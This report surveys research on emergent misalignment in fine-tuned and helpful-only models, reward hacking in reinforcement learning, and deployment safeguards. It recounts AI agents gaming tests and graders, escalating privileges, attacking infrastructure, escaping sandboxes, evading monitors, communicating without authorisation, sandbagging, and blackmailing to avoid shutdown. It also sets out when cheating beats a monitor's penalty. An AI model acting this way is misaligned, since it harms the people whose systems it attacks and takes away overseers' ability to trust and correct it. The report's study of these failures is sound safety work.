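The two studies conflict less than they seem to. The second OpenAI experiment tested whether earlier safety training changes the effect of bad data, while Khursheed and colleagues mostly tested what helpful-only training does by itself. A helpful-only model can start with more faults than a safety-trained model and still respond to bad advice in the same way.

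The 7% score is evidence of such faults. Wang and colleagues had trained the model to answer requests for cruel insults and self-harm instructions, and it then produced similar material for people who hadn't asked for it. They consider this a likely side effect of helpful-only training. The later study also found that the training can affect behaviour beyond the requests it targets, and the two findings differ mainly in how far that effect extends.

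Part of that difference comes from how misalignment was defined. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI counted an answer as misaligned if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted illegal or unethical acts. They explicitly did not count a desire for more power. Helpful-only Sonnet 4 mostly expressed a wish for fewer restrictions, so it could have scored close to zero on their measure and still counted as misaligned on the other. Jinx's criminal suggestions would have counted under both.

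Khursheed and colleagues also found large differences in misalignment between existing helpful-only models and couldn't trace them to particular training methods. A single GPT-4o version with narrow faults fits within that range. Because the models vary so much, that version and Jinx are each weak evidence about helpful-only models in general.

Later training can widen the gap between helpful-only and safety-trained models. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned helpful-only GPT-4o on ordinary human-written data, its misalignment rose to as much as three times its original level, mostly in areas where it already had problems. After similar training, the safety-trained GPT-4o showed misalignment only once its answers were fairly incoherent.

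When Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning to reward versions of o3-mini for inaccurate answers, the helpful-only version became substantially more misaligned than the safety-trained one. They suggest that a model's starting behaviour matters more when it learns from its own answers. Their finding that safety training makes no difference therefore holds only for supervised fine-tuning.

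### How far emergent misalignment replicates

The effect is real but depends heavily on the training data and the model. Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced it in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with up to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and matching copies on secure code. They had each copy complete 240 neutral sentences, such as one about what it would do after a betrayal. They counted a model as emergently misaligned if its insecure-code copy scored significantly worse than its secure-code copy.

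Each of the 12 models went through the experiment twice, with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, showed the effect both times. Three others showed it once. The effect tended to be stronger in larger models, with a correlation of 0.67 between size and severity.

Misalignment also appeared late in training. In the affected runs, the models had learned an average of 93% of the insecure-coding task before misalignment became detectable. Schreiber and Goldstein conclude that developers can often avoid the problem by stopping training earlier.

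Training on reckless medical advice, however, misaligned all 12 models, and early stopping couldn't prevent this without losing more than a tenth of the task performance. The training examples were about endangering people, which is close to what the test measured, so some of the apparent spread of misalignment may just be the models doing what they had learned. Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge this overlap.

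*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* describes small models that, after training on three other datasets, gave misaligned answers 40% of the time and coherent ones 99% of the time. The effect appeared even in a model with only 0.5 billion parameters. The two-out-of-12 result therefore applies to insecure code under one training setup and shouldn't be read as the general rate.

For helpful-only models, the medical result is probably the better guide. Examples of helping with crimes resemble tests of harmful intent more than insecure code does, so misalignment may begin while the model is still learning to comply, which would make early stopping less useful. None of these studies tested that directly, but Khursheed and colleagues found that misalignment generally grew during anti-refusal training.

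How misalignment is measured can also change the results. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and scored eight kinds of bad behaviour separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They found that models with nearly the same overall misalignment rate often misbehaved in quite different ways, and they warn that rates depend on the questions, the judge and the cut-off score. The 7% for GPT-4o and the 40% for the small models came from different tests, so the difference between them is meaningless.

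### Why compliance training might spread

Researchers disagree about why narrow training has such broad effects. Three explanations matter most for helpful-only models: the model may have taken on a different character, the tone of the training answers may have shaped it, or the training may have damaged an internal mechanism that several good behaviours share.

The first explanation is that a model learns during pretraining to imitate many kinds of people, including malicious ones. If fine-tuning then rewards bad answers, strengthening a malicious character is an efficient way to produce them, and this also strengthens the character's other habits. Wang and colleagues found evidence for this by splitting GPT-4o's activations into about two million features and identifying which ones became stronger after fine-tuning on bad data. One of these features was most active on quotations from morally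 questionable characters. Strengthening this "toxic persona" feature in the original model made it misaligned, and weakening it in the misaligned models made them behave better.

Training on bad data also weakened features linked to the ordinary assistant. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* (Dupré la Tour, December 2025) describes a feature that is strongly active at the start of assistant replies. Restoring it brought misalignment below 1% in all the misaligned models tested, without making them incoherent.

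These experiments used bad advice and insecure code, so applying their results to compliance training requires some extrapolation. Still, the character explanation accounts for much of what Khursheed and colleagues saw. Jinx and Sonnet 4.5 behaved as if the original assistant were still there beneath the compliance, and teaching a new character reduced both the regret and the misalignment.

But the constitution itself may not account for all of the improvement. Wang and colleagues found that 120 examples of secure code almost eliminated misalignment in a GPT-4o model that had been trained on insecure code. The conversations about the constitution may have helped simply because they contained good answers. However, the plain anti-refusal recipe also included harmless maths problems and still produced misalignment. A clearer test would replace the conversations about the constitution with an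 equal amount of ordinary conversation that also contains good answers.

There is also some evidence that the tone of the training answers matters. In a comment on the helpful-only study, a reader described a week of his own experiments. Models trained to answer harmful requests with plain, neutral instructions became much less misaligned than models trained on openly obedient or enthusiastic answers. Adding requests about extreme subjects such as torture did not increase the misalignment already caused by requests about drugs, weapons and sabotage. These results are informal and have no published figures, but they could explain why answers from three different models misaligned Qwen to different degrees.

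Tone can have an effect even when the content isn't harmful. The blog post *Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code* reports broad changes after training on swearing. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the character explanation, because an assistant that is delighted to help with a crime suggests a particular sort of character. But the practical advice differs, because if tone causes most of the damage, a developer could make a cleaner helpful-only model just by rewriting the training answers in a flat style.

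The third explanation is that fine-tuning wears away earlier safety training. Giordani (2025), in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*, compared three versions of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model: the pretrained model, the finished assistant, and a copy of the assistant trained on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to produce a sentence about wanting to kill dangerous humans. The probability was low for the assistant and similarly high for the other two. He also found a direction in the activations that both insecure code and other harmful answers triggered. On his account, the bad behaviour dated from pretraining, and fine-tuning uncovered it by disturbing a mechanism that had suppressed it everywhere.

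Schreiber and Goldstein's results lend this some support. Models that started out better aligned deteriorated more after training on insecure code, as expected if they had more alignment to lose. However, Schreiber and Goldstein caution that these models may simply be more sensitive to any fine-tuning.

Other results are difficult to explain by erosion alone. Helpful-only GPT-4o had no safety training to erode, yet training on bad data misaligned it as much as the ordinary version. Pretrained models often became more misaligned than finished assistants after anti-refusal training, although they should have had less safety behaviour to erode. Defenders of the theory could reply that some pretrained models already tend to refuse, so they do have some safety behaviour to erode.

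Giordani's own comparison of insecure code with educational examples also complicates the idea that training simply damages the model. Both sets contain the same flawed code, but in the educational set the user gives a legitimate purpose for it, such as testing a security scanner. Betley and colleagues found that training on the educational set did not cause misalignment. Giordani calculated how each example would change the assistant's weights and found that the two sets often pushed the weights in unrelated or opposite directions. What the model learned depended on what the answer implied about the assistant's intentions, as the character explanation would predict.

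Abliteration can help separate the explanations because it gives the model no character or tone to copy. If it still causes side effects, damage to a shared direction becomes a more likely explanation. The abliterated Qwen showed some misalignment and often validated delusions, but ordinary Qwen3.5 may have some of the same faults. The reader who tested different tones found that abliteration left the original model's tendencies largely intact. Another commenter reported that abliteration made a model more likely to repeat popular falsehoods, even though the true answer could still be identified from its activations.

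The explanations may overlap, since a character and a shared mechanism can both appear as directions in a model's activations. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) cites work that found similar misalignment directions in separately fine-tuned models, but notes that this doesn't establish whether the same internal components produce them. In *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) describe the possibility that becoming misaligned in general takes a smaller change to the weights than becoming misaligned in one subject. That would help explain why the effect spreads, whatever the mechanism.

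For models trained to comply, the character explanation currently accounts for the most evidence, including the regret and the success of the constitution. It is less useful for abliterated models, which were never trained on examples of the behaviour. As Domingues and colleagues point out, researchers have supported each account with different models, data and training methods, so the results don't show which account is right. A direct comparison would make three copies of one assistant, train one on neutral compliance and another on enthusiastic compliance, abliterate the third, and then give all three the same harmless questions.

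## What training for task success adds

Compliance training changes how a model responds when someone asks for something harmful. But much of the misconduct that AI companies reported in 2026 began with harmless requests that no assistant should refuse, such as filling in a spreadsheet or recreating a software library. The models misbehaved in how they did the work, and developers trace much of that behaviour to reinforcement learning that rewards task success.

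Fewer refusals and stronger pressure to finish the task are different things, but they are easy to confuse because a research model can have both. The OpenAI prototype that carried out most of the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face ran with reduced refusals, and OpenAI had also trained it to keep going on hard problems. But either can occur alone. A helpful-only model may explain how to make a weapon and still do ordinary coding honestly. Claude Sonnet 3.7, by contrast, was a safety-trained public assistant that tended to reward hack. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company didn't detect this until late in training. Training such a model to refuse more requests wouldn't address the reward hacking, because it happens on harmless requests.

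### When cheating pays

Developers do this training in environments. An environment is a task together with the files and tools the model can use and, usually, an automatic check of the result. A simple reward for each attempt takes the task score and subtracts a penalty for any misconduct that a monitor catches:

R = T − cM

T is 1 if the attempt passes the check and 0 if it fails. M is 1 if the monitor catches misconduct and 0 otherwise, and c is the size of the penalty.

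Suppose, with invented numbers, that cheating passes the check half the time and the monitor catches it 80% of the time. A cheating attempt then earns 0.5 − 0.8c on average. An honest attempt earns h, the probability of solving the task honestly, as long as the monitor makes no false accusations. Cheating therefore pays when

0.5 − 0.8c > h, or equivalently c < (0.5 − h) / 0.8

On an impossible task, where h is 0, the model gains by cheating if c is below 0.625. That threshold falls to 0.125 on a task that the model solves honestly 40% of the time.

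A penalty of 0.3 falls between those limits. Cheating then earns 0.26 on average, less than the 0.4 from honest work on the solvable task, so training discourages cheating there. On the impossible task, honest work earns nothing, so cheating is still the best strategy. A developer who chose the penalty by watching the model only on solvable tasks would think it was large enough.

The size of the gap also affects how quickly the model learns. In a simplified model with only two strategies, honest and cheating, each training step strengthens the preference for cheating in proportion to

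x(1 − x)(0.5 − 0.8c − h)

where x is how often the model already cheats. With no penalty, the last bracket is 0.5 on the impossible task and 0.1 on the solvable one. At the same x, the model learns to cheat five times as fast on the impossible task. Broken tasks therefore teach cheating fastest, because no honest success competes with it.

A real training run mixes impossible and solvable tasks. If the model can't tell them apart and cheats equally often on both, what it learns depends on the average difference in reward between cheating and honest work. With a penalty of 0.2, cheating earns 0.34 more than honest work on the impossible task and 0.06 less on the solvable one, so it earns more overall once more than 15% of the tasks are impossible. A model that can recognise impossible tasks may instead learn to cheat only on those, and adding more solvable tasks wouldn't remove that incentive.

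Penalising only misconduct a monitor catches also rewards the model for hiding misconduct. The table uses the same example to show the penalty needed to remove the advantage of cheating, before and after the model learns to avoid detection.

| Chance of honest success | Penalty needed if the monitor catches 80% of cheating | Penalty needed if it catches 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| 20% | 0.375 | 1.5 |
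| 40% | 0.125 | 0.5 |
| 50% or more | None | None |

### What OpenAI found in its training runs

After the July break-in, OpenAI reviewed the training of the models involved. It checked chains of thought, actions and final answers from past training and evaluation runs for misconduct that earlier checks had missed. The prototype that drove the attack is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained it for abilities including persistence and collaboration between agents, and didn't intend to release it. Only a small number of staff used it, for internal research.

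In one training task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It could send inputs to the hidden library and compare the outputs with its own. The agent found a flaw that let it write files into the library's environment, which gave it direct access to the library. It then submitted an exact copy. The attempt earned a positive reward, so training reinforced this behaviour.

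In another task, an agent had to publish a post on a locally hosted social media site with an update time of noon on 22 April 2025. The interface had no way to set the time. The agent explored its surroundings and found that its browser had root privileges, meaning full control of the machine. It used them to give itself root access, then changed the time through a running process. This also earned a positive reward.

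The timestamp task was impossible with the tools the agent was supposed to use, so it closely resembles the invented case in which h is 0. The library task had an honest solution, but that solution was probably slower and less certain than copying the answer.

OpenAI says that it tries to fix faulty tasks, but that unstable infrastructure, small configuration errors and the scale of its training make it hard to ensure that every problem has an intended solution. In May 2026, for example, it unintentionally made a training task impossible by asking an agent without internet access to complete a spreadsheet using material behind Google Drive links. After working on the task for a long time, the agent tried and failed to get online by attacking the server that supplied its software packages.

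OpenAI found that cheating rose over the training runs that contributed to the July incident. In at least one run behind the prototype, attempts to probe infrastructure outside the task also became more common. Most of the cheating was fairly mild, such as finding answers on public websites or in a project's version history. OpenAI notes that developers often want an intelligent agent to find shortcuts, which makes it hard to decide what training should punish.

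Persistence matters because reinforcement learning can only strengthen a cheat that the model has tried. In the formula above, nothing changes while x is 0. An agent that gives up on the timestamp task gets no reward and learns no trick, while one that keeps trying other approaches may eventually find one that works. Persistence also helps on difficult tasks with an honest solution, so a developer can't simply train the model to give up sooner.

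Training agents to collaborate also led to unauthorised communication. OpenAI trains its frontier models to share work between agents through an official messaging tool. In rare cases during training, agents without that tool found other ways to communicate. One agent would leave notes in shared storage, often as a memory aid, and another would find them and infer that other agents were present. Training then reinforced this behaviour. In the run that OpenAI measured, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as sharing data that agents weren't supposed to share, rose sharply. OpenAI believes agents first behaved this way because they generalised from the official tool, where working together had earned rewards.

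The models also sometimes tried to hide their cheating from automatic graders by erasing or altering their outputs, or by inserting malicious code into the container that ran the grader. Their chains of thought described these attempts openly, and OpenAI found little evidence that the models tried to fool human reviewers. OpenAI also says that the attempts it saw to manipulate records of tool use did not affect the logs that its graders and monitors received.

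A penalty for caught cheating could encourage this sort of concealment. However, OpenAI hasn't published how the prototype's reward weighted the task score against any penalty for misconduct, so outsiders can't put real numbers into the worked example.

The review provides good evidence that training sometimes rewarded cheating and that cheating became more frequent, but weaker evidence that those rewards caused the whole increase. The model was presumably becoming more capable during training, so it may have found flaws that it would have missed earlier. A matching run without the faulty tasks would have helped to separate these causes, but OpenAI doesn't report one.

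### From reward hacking to reward-seeking

A model that copies one hidden library may have learned only to exploit that particular flaw, or it may have learned to do whatever raises its score. OpenAI calls the broader behaviour reward-seeking, meaning that a model forms an idea of what its grader rewards and acts on it. The grader can be a reward model in training, the scoring system in a test or a monitor in deployment. The definition covers both models that value a high score for its own sake and models that pursue it for another purpose, such as avoiding modification.

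OpenAI reports that versions of several frontier models saved partway through training reason explicitly about what the grader will reward, without any special prompt. A model can apply this reasoning to a task it hasn't seen before, where a memorised trick would be useless. The reasoning doesn't prove that a model will cheat, since it may think about the grader and still answer honestly.

Fortune (2026) reports that Redwood Research, an outside group OpenAI brought in to examine its agents' behaviour, described the July break-in as score-seeking misalignment rather than a longer-term scheme. On that reading, a strong tendency to raise the score and a willingness to ignore boundaries would have been enough to cause the break-in, even without a hostile aim.

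### Experiments on how cheating spreads

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported that language models that learned to reward hack in Anthropic's own training environments also became misaligned on unrelated tests. These models learned the narrow bad behaviour from their own successful attempts, whereas most earlier studies of emergent misalignment trained models on example answers that contained it.

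The details come from a replication at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe two versions of the original experiment. In one, the prompt told the model about possible cheats. In the other, the model first trained on synthetic documents that described the cheats, so it knew about them without a prompt. Both versions then used reinforcement learning on programming problems with three known weaknesses:

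- The model could return an object that claimed to be equal to anything, so every comparison with the correct answer succeeded.
- It could end the program with a code that signals success before any test ran.
- It could add a file that changed the test report to "passed".

Anthropic's training methods and Claude's weights are private, so Golechha and colleagues rebuilt the experiment with four open models. These were the Olmo 3 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. The researchers gave passing the tests four times the weight of correct formatting and did not penalize cheating.

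This is close to the worked example with c set to 0, and the problems were hard enough to keep h low too. The researchers had switched to harder problems and filtered them until Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved only about 5%. They say this helped produce more consistent reward hacking, especially in the more capable models. They were also changing other parts of their training, so this doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty, but it is consistent with the prediction that cheating spreads fastest when honest work seldom succeeds.

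In the prompted version, the instructions described the cheats and asked the models not to use them, but all four models still learned to cheat under most settings. In the version with synthetic documents, both Olmo models learned to cheat and the two GPT-OSS models did not.

Misalignment was much less consistent than cheating. Golechha and colleagues used corrected versions of the six tests from the original study and combined the results into an overall score. In the prompted version, the most misaligned runs scored between 4% and 6.4%. The highest score in the version with documents was 12.8%, from a copy of Olmo 7B. Most of that came from one test, Frame Colleague, where the model gave misaligned answers 65% of the time. Its rate was 5.5% or lower on every other test for which the researchers list results.

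The comparison models went through the same reinforcement learning with the cheats disabled. Compared with its counterpart, Olmo 32B trained on the documents became significantly more misaligned. The increase for Olmo 7B was less certain, because its comparison model had also become more misaligned. When the researchers accidentally combined the documents with the prompts, GPT-OSS 120B learned to cheat and became significantly less misaligned. So learning to cheat in coding problems doesn't reliably make a model more misaligned in other situations, at least in models of this size.

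The two studies also found different effects from the synthetic documents. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that training on the documents alone didn't raise their misalignment score, while Golechha and colleagues found that it raised the score in Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS 120B before any reinforcement learning. Some of the misalignment in the replication may therefore come from training on documents about cheating instead of from rewarding the models for it.

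Developers often add a KL penalty to the reward, which discourages a model from moving too far from its starting behaviour. With this penalty, some models in the replication learned to cheat while their written reasoning described a real attempt to solve the problem. Without it, the models mentioned the cheat more often but were also more misaligned. A monitor that relies on written reasoning could therefore miss cheating in a model that scores better on tests of misalignment.

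Anthropic has since run a larger experiment. Its researchers trained an Opus-class model on 80 of the company's real environments. This model was far closer to a commercial product than the open models. In each environment, monitoring had caught a model reward hacking during an actual training run, or a quality review had found that cheating was possible. Anthropic wanted to see what its training might have produced without the checks that normally remove such environments.

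The resulting model pursued high scores even when this meant taking potentially harmful actions. In simulations based partly on the 2026 cyber incidents, it broke out of its sandbox and attacked simulated systems belonging to its developer and other companies. It would tamper with its own reward function and give advice on building biological weapons if that would satisfy a grader. It also repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring so it could cheat on a task.

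Anthropic ran the same cybersecurity simulations on the model from before this training and on several of its public models. None misbehaved to the same degree. Because Anthropic could compare the trained model with the original, its study gives stronger evidence that rewarding cheats can cause serious misconduct than OpenAI's review does. It also goes well beyond the replication, which used smaller models trained on a narrow set of coding cheats.

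The experiment is weaker evidence about how often ordinary training has this effect, because Anthropic deliberately filled the training with faulty environments, while a normal run contains many sound ones. Another language model simulated the results of every tool call, and if the trained model suspected this, it might have acted differently on a real network. Anthropic says that cheating in training is not the only cause of misalignment, or even of the incidents it reported in 2026.

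### Safety training that covered only conversations

Developers normally give models safety training as well as task rewards, hoping that the safety training will keep an agent within its limits. Anthropic's experience with Claude 4 suggests that its success depends on the kinds of situations it includes.

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) returns to an earlier Anthropic study that placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas. Some models took extreme actions, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. This behaviour was one of several problems found in the alignment assessment of Claude 4, Anthropic's leading model family at the time.

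Anthropic now attributes the problem largely to a gap in its safety training. The vast majority of that training used human feedback on ordinary chats, with no examples of an agent using tools. This was enough for models used mostly for chat, but it didn't carry over well to agentic work. To investigate, the company ran a reduced version of its post-training, focused on the alignment data, on a smaller, Haiku-class model. The rate of agentic misconduct fell only slightly and levelled off early in training.

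The blackmail scenarios show that an assistant can behave well in conversation, and refuse harmful requests, without having learned comparable restraint as an agent. They didn't test reward hacking, so they don't show how a task reward changes behaviour. But if the rest of the assistant's training rewards finishing tasks in any way that passes the check, its chat training may do little to counteract that.

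### Repairing the training

The worked example suggests that a developer can fix or remove broken tasks, improve the monitor, increase the penalty, or change what the model learns when it cheats. Anthropic and OpenAI have tried or announced versions of most of these remedies, though neither has published enough for readers to compare them.

In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs of reward hacking. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" in its code comments and replies, even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. Anthropic thinks it learned this in environments whose prompts mentioned one. The model also gamed an honesty reward by piling on disclaimers and caveats. The company returned to a version saved before these habits appeared, changed the environments so the model wouldn't learn them again, and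 resumed training.

Models can game honesty rewards as they can any others. The notes to a nonexistent reviewer are a small example of behaviour spreading beyond the environments that produced it. Developers can use a rollback to remove behaviour they have noticed, but not habits that go undetected or were already present in the earlier version.

By spring, Anthropic was producing new environments faster than its systems could vet them, and people had to judge each one that the automatic checks flagged. In April the company froze all changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system. During the freeze it flagged more than 10% of the environments in its production mix for problems including reward hacking, broken tasks and misconfiguration, and reinstated them only after they were fixed. Anthropic doesn't say how many of these environments had impossible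 tasks, so the 10% can't be compared directly with the 15% in the invented example.

The new checks still missed some faults. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, so the faulty environments stayed in training too long. Anthropic is tightening the rules for dismissing a warning. It suspects that its quality control prevented worse incidents, and that the remaining gaps contributed to the ones that occurred.

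Anthropic also found that it had accidentally trained on the model's chain of thought in some runs. If a monitor's judgement of that reasoning affects the reward, a model can learn to write reasoning that looks acceptable while continuing to cheat. In the worked example, this would make cheating harder to detect, so a larger penalty would be needed. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that the error affected around 8% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and was at least the second independent incident of its kind. The 8% figure doesn't by itself establish that the model learned to hide its reasoning. Anthropic has since added technical protections against the mistake.

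After the July incidents, Anthropic paused its higher-risk environments for several weeks and built a classifier to detect attempts to probe or escape them. It modified the version used in training to avoid giving the model an incentive to evade the classifier. The company now asks outside organisations that test its models with reduced cyber safeguards to confirm that each challenge is solvable in principle, because agents often look for other routes when a task is impossible.

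OpenAI plans to expand its use of reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour in reinforcement learning, and to make these models more sensitive and consistent. It will also set thresholds for how severe misconduct must be before it intervenes during a training run. In terms of the worked example, these steps are meant to make detection more likely and penalties more dependable. OpenAI lists them as work in progress and doesn't report how much they reduce cheating.

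A different approach accepts that models will sometimes cheat and tries to keep this from leading to other bad behaviour. One idea is to teach a model beforehand that reward hacking is compatible with being a good assistant, so that learning to do it doesn't worsen the model's character. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) tests this by training a model on about 56,000 synthetic documents with this message, then on 103 coding problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The model can pass these tests by hardcoding the expected outputs or by ending the program before the tests run. The paper concludes that the documents do not protect the model from emergent misalignment.

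Similarly, in the work on helpful-only models, synthetic documents changed how a model described its character but also made it sandbag more. Documents can change what a model says it believes without reliably controlling what it learns from rewards. Anthropic reports more encouraging results from adding environments designed to train good behaviour, which it says can substantially reduce reward hacking and reward-seeking.

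Testing the finished model gives only partial protection. Anthropic says its pre-release audits didn't indicate misalignment as severe as the 2026 incidents revealed. It has since added tests aimed at this behaviour, including a misconfigured hacking exercise with no permitted solution. Such a test recreates the conditions that most reward cheating, so it should reveal more than a set of solvable tasks. The company also says that monitoring training and reducing reward hacking become harder as models advance.

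### What employees say about unreleased models

Staff at Anthropic and OpenAI have made broader claims than the published evidence supports so far. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that many employees no longer believe their companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. The report draws on more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates.

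They told Mills that the unreleased models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, if not impossible, to control in internal tests. They partly blamed reinforcement learning, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, including by bypassing safety guardrails. Some thought the problem could be solved, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models entirely. Several feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

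There are enough sources that the concern is unlikely to belong to just one or two unhappy employees. But the account is better evidence of worry inside the companies than of how the models behave, because it gives no measurements and readers can't tell which models each person had seen or how they came to speak to a reporter.

The claim about reward gaming fits what both companies have published. There is less public evidence that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a deceptive cover story for human monitors. OpenAI found that the models in the July incident described their attempts to deceive graders very openly. The unreleased models may be different. The small models in the UK replication did sometimes cheat while writing misleading reasoning, but that doesn't confirm what the employees described.

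An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so had drawbacks, and said as an example that it had delayed pretraining a recent model to allow more security work.

Some of the people Mills interviewed favour keeping the most capable models inside the companies. That would limit public access, but staff would still train the models and use them as agents. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," Anthropic's spokesperson said. OpenAI had never planned to release the model that led the July break-in.

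## What the safeguards around a deployed model change

Refusal training and task rewards both change a model's weights. An agent in a finished product also has several protections outside the weights. OpenAI's models had few of these when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and OpenAI has since tried to measure how much difference the missing protections would have made.

### One request through the product

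Suppose a programmer asks a coding agent to update a software project and get its tests to pass. One package the project needs is on a server the agent isn't allowed to access. The request is harmless, but the agent can't complete it the way the programmer expects.

An input classifier screens a request before it reaches the model. It can block a dangerous request or, as with Claude Fable, send it to a weaker model. Input classifiers mainly protect against users who ask for something harmful. They do little about an agent that misbehaves on an innocent task, because the request itself is harmless. Research runs often omit these classifiers, and OpenAI leaves its production classifiers off when it measures hacking ability.

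The model then receives the system prompt along with the request. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, this prompt encourages the model to stay within bounds and avoid harmful actions. The prompt can make some choices less likely, but it can't block anything.

The harness can set firmer limits because it controls which tools, files and networks the agent can use. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the default mode in Codex, where the agent can read files, edit those in a chosen folder and run local commands within that boundary. The user must first approve anything else, including many ordinary network calls.

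Research runs also use a system prompt and a harness, but these may differ from the product's. OpenAI tests research models with lighter, more generic prompts. In ExploitGym, the hacking test that led to the July incident, OpenAI also let some agents reason for far longer than its public products allow.

At this point, the model can report that the package is out of reach or look for a way around the restriction. Its choice depends on its instructions, the request and the results of its earlier actions. Every run includes this choice, but a research model may not have finished the safety training that the public version receives.

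If the agent tries to contact the server, the product can review that action before it happens. In Codex's auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026, a separate agent does this review. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions inside the company, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox and needed no review. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

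Manual approval would have interrupted someone for each of the 720 actions. Trębacz and colleagues argue that frequent interruptions are themselves a risk, because frustrated users switch to a mode in which the environment enforces no rules. Auto-review is meant to avoid this, but it only checks actions that cross the sandbox boundary, so its value depends on where that boundary is. The models in the July incident ran without auto-review.

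An output classifier checks what the model writes, so it can catch exploit code or dangerous instructions that an innocent-looking request produced. If it checks only the final answer, it can't stop commands the agent has already run. In the package example, the final answer might report only that the tests pass. Cyber capability tests normally leave this classifier off too.

Monitoring covers the agent's work over a longer period. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes its purpose as detecting unauthorised behaviour so that people can intervene before an incident gets worse. Before July, OpenAI focused its monitoring of models' reasoning more on internal coding work than on research runs.

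According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, if the model is at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI estimates that this adds 20% to the computing cost of running the models it monitors. A research run at OpenAI may therefore have monitoring even when its classifiers are off.

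### The hundredfold reduction

After the incident, OpenAI built an evaluation to measure how often a model compromises infrastructure outside its task while working on ExploitGym. OpenAI compared a production harness and system prompt with the lighter prompts it uses for research models. In preliminary experiments, the production harness and system prompt could reduce this rate to less than 1% of its baseline.

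The same technical report also gives the result as a drop of "over 100x". One passage attributes it to the ChatGPT harness and system prompt, the other to those of Codex. The figures agree, so both passages may describe a single experiment, but OpenAI doesn't explain why they name different products. The discrepancy matters because the two products give a model different tools and instructions.

OpenAI also doesn't publish the baseline. If models compromised outside systems in half of the original runs, a hundredfold reduction would leave 5,000 cases per million runs. If they did so in one run out of 100, it would leave 100 cases per million.

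The harness and the prompt both changed in this comparison, so it doesn't show how much each contributed to the reduction. A prompt may lead a model not to attack a server, while a harness may remove the tool the model would have used. Someone who copied only the prompt into another product might get a much smaller reduction.

The evaluation also warrants caution because OpenAI designed it after learning what had gone wrong and has an interest in showing that its products are safer than the models in the incident. OpenAI doesn't say which model it tested or how many runs it used. It says the rate "can" drop this far, but not how often the reduction was smaller.

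Even so, the result is a good reason not to generalise directly from the July behaviour to ChatGPT or Codex. If the reduction were only tenfold, the same model would still do this far less often in a product than in the research setup.

A test with a production harness may still differ from real use. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, from December 2026, reports that models with high rates of "metagaming" (roughly, reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in production than in comparable test cases. Models that scored better on the test also tended to behave better in production, so the test was useful for comparing models even though its rates differed from those in production. OpenAI says it is still working to cover more deployment harnesses in its evaluations.

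### Why a prompt's effect depends on the weights

A system prompt is text, and the model's weights determine how that text affects the next action. The reduction that OpenAI measured can be written as

R(θ) = P(violation | production setup, θ) / P(violation | research setup, θ)

Here θ stands for the weights, and a violation is an attack on infrastructure outside the task. OpenAI's result means R was below 0.01 for whatever model it tested. Both probabilities depend on θ, so changing the model can change either one.

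Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A commits violations in 20% of research runs and 0.1% of runs with the production setup. Its R, the production rate divided by the research rate, is 0.005. Model B received more reward in training for finishing tasks in forbidden ways, and its rate falls only from 40% to 20%, so its R is 0.5. Both models receive the same instruction to stay within bounds, but model B has learned in training that ignoring such limits brings reward.

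Instructions have failed in this way before, with the helpful-only models that ignored prompts to refuse and the open models in the UK replication that usually learned to cheat despite being asked not to. GPT-6 Cyber, by contrast, almost always stayed within its limits without OpenAI's deployment safety prompts, so adding the prompts could prevent very few violations.

The incident report supports treating each model separately. On 19 July, another internal model used material left by the earlier agents to regain administrator access to one of OpenAI's systems. OpenAI says that this model came from the same family as Astra but had different post-training, "where much of a model's behavior is shaped". If the difference in post-training is a reason not to assume that Astra would act like this model, the same caution applies to assuming that a prompt would restrain both equally well.

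The prompt's effect may also change as a single model's training continues, because more reinforcement learning changes the weights. A developer would need to measure the effect again on the new version.

### What the other layers would have caught

OpenAI also ran its auto-review model on records of agents' attempts, or rollouts, from the July incident. In these preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each rollout examined. The company doesn't give the number of rollouts or the exact share of actions flagged.

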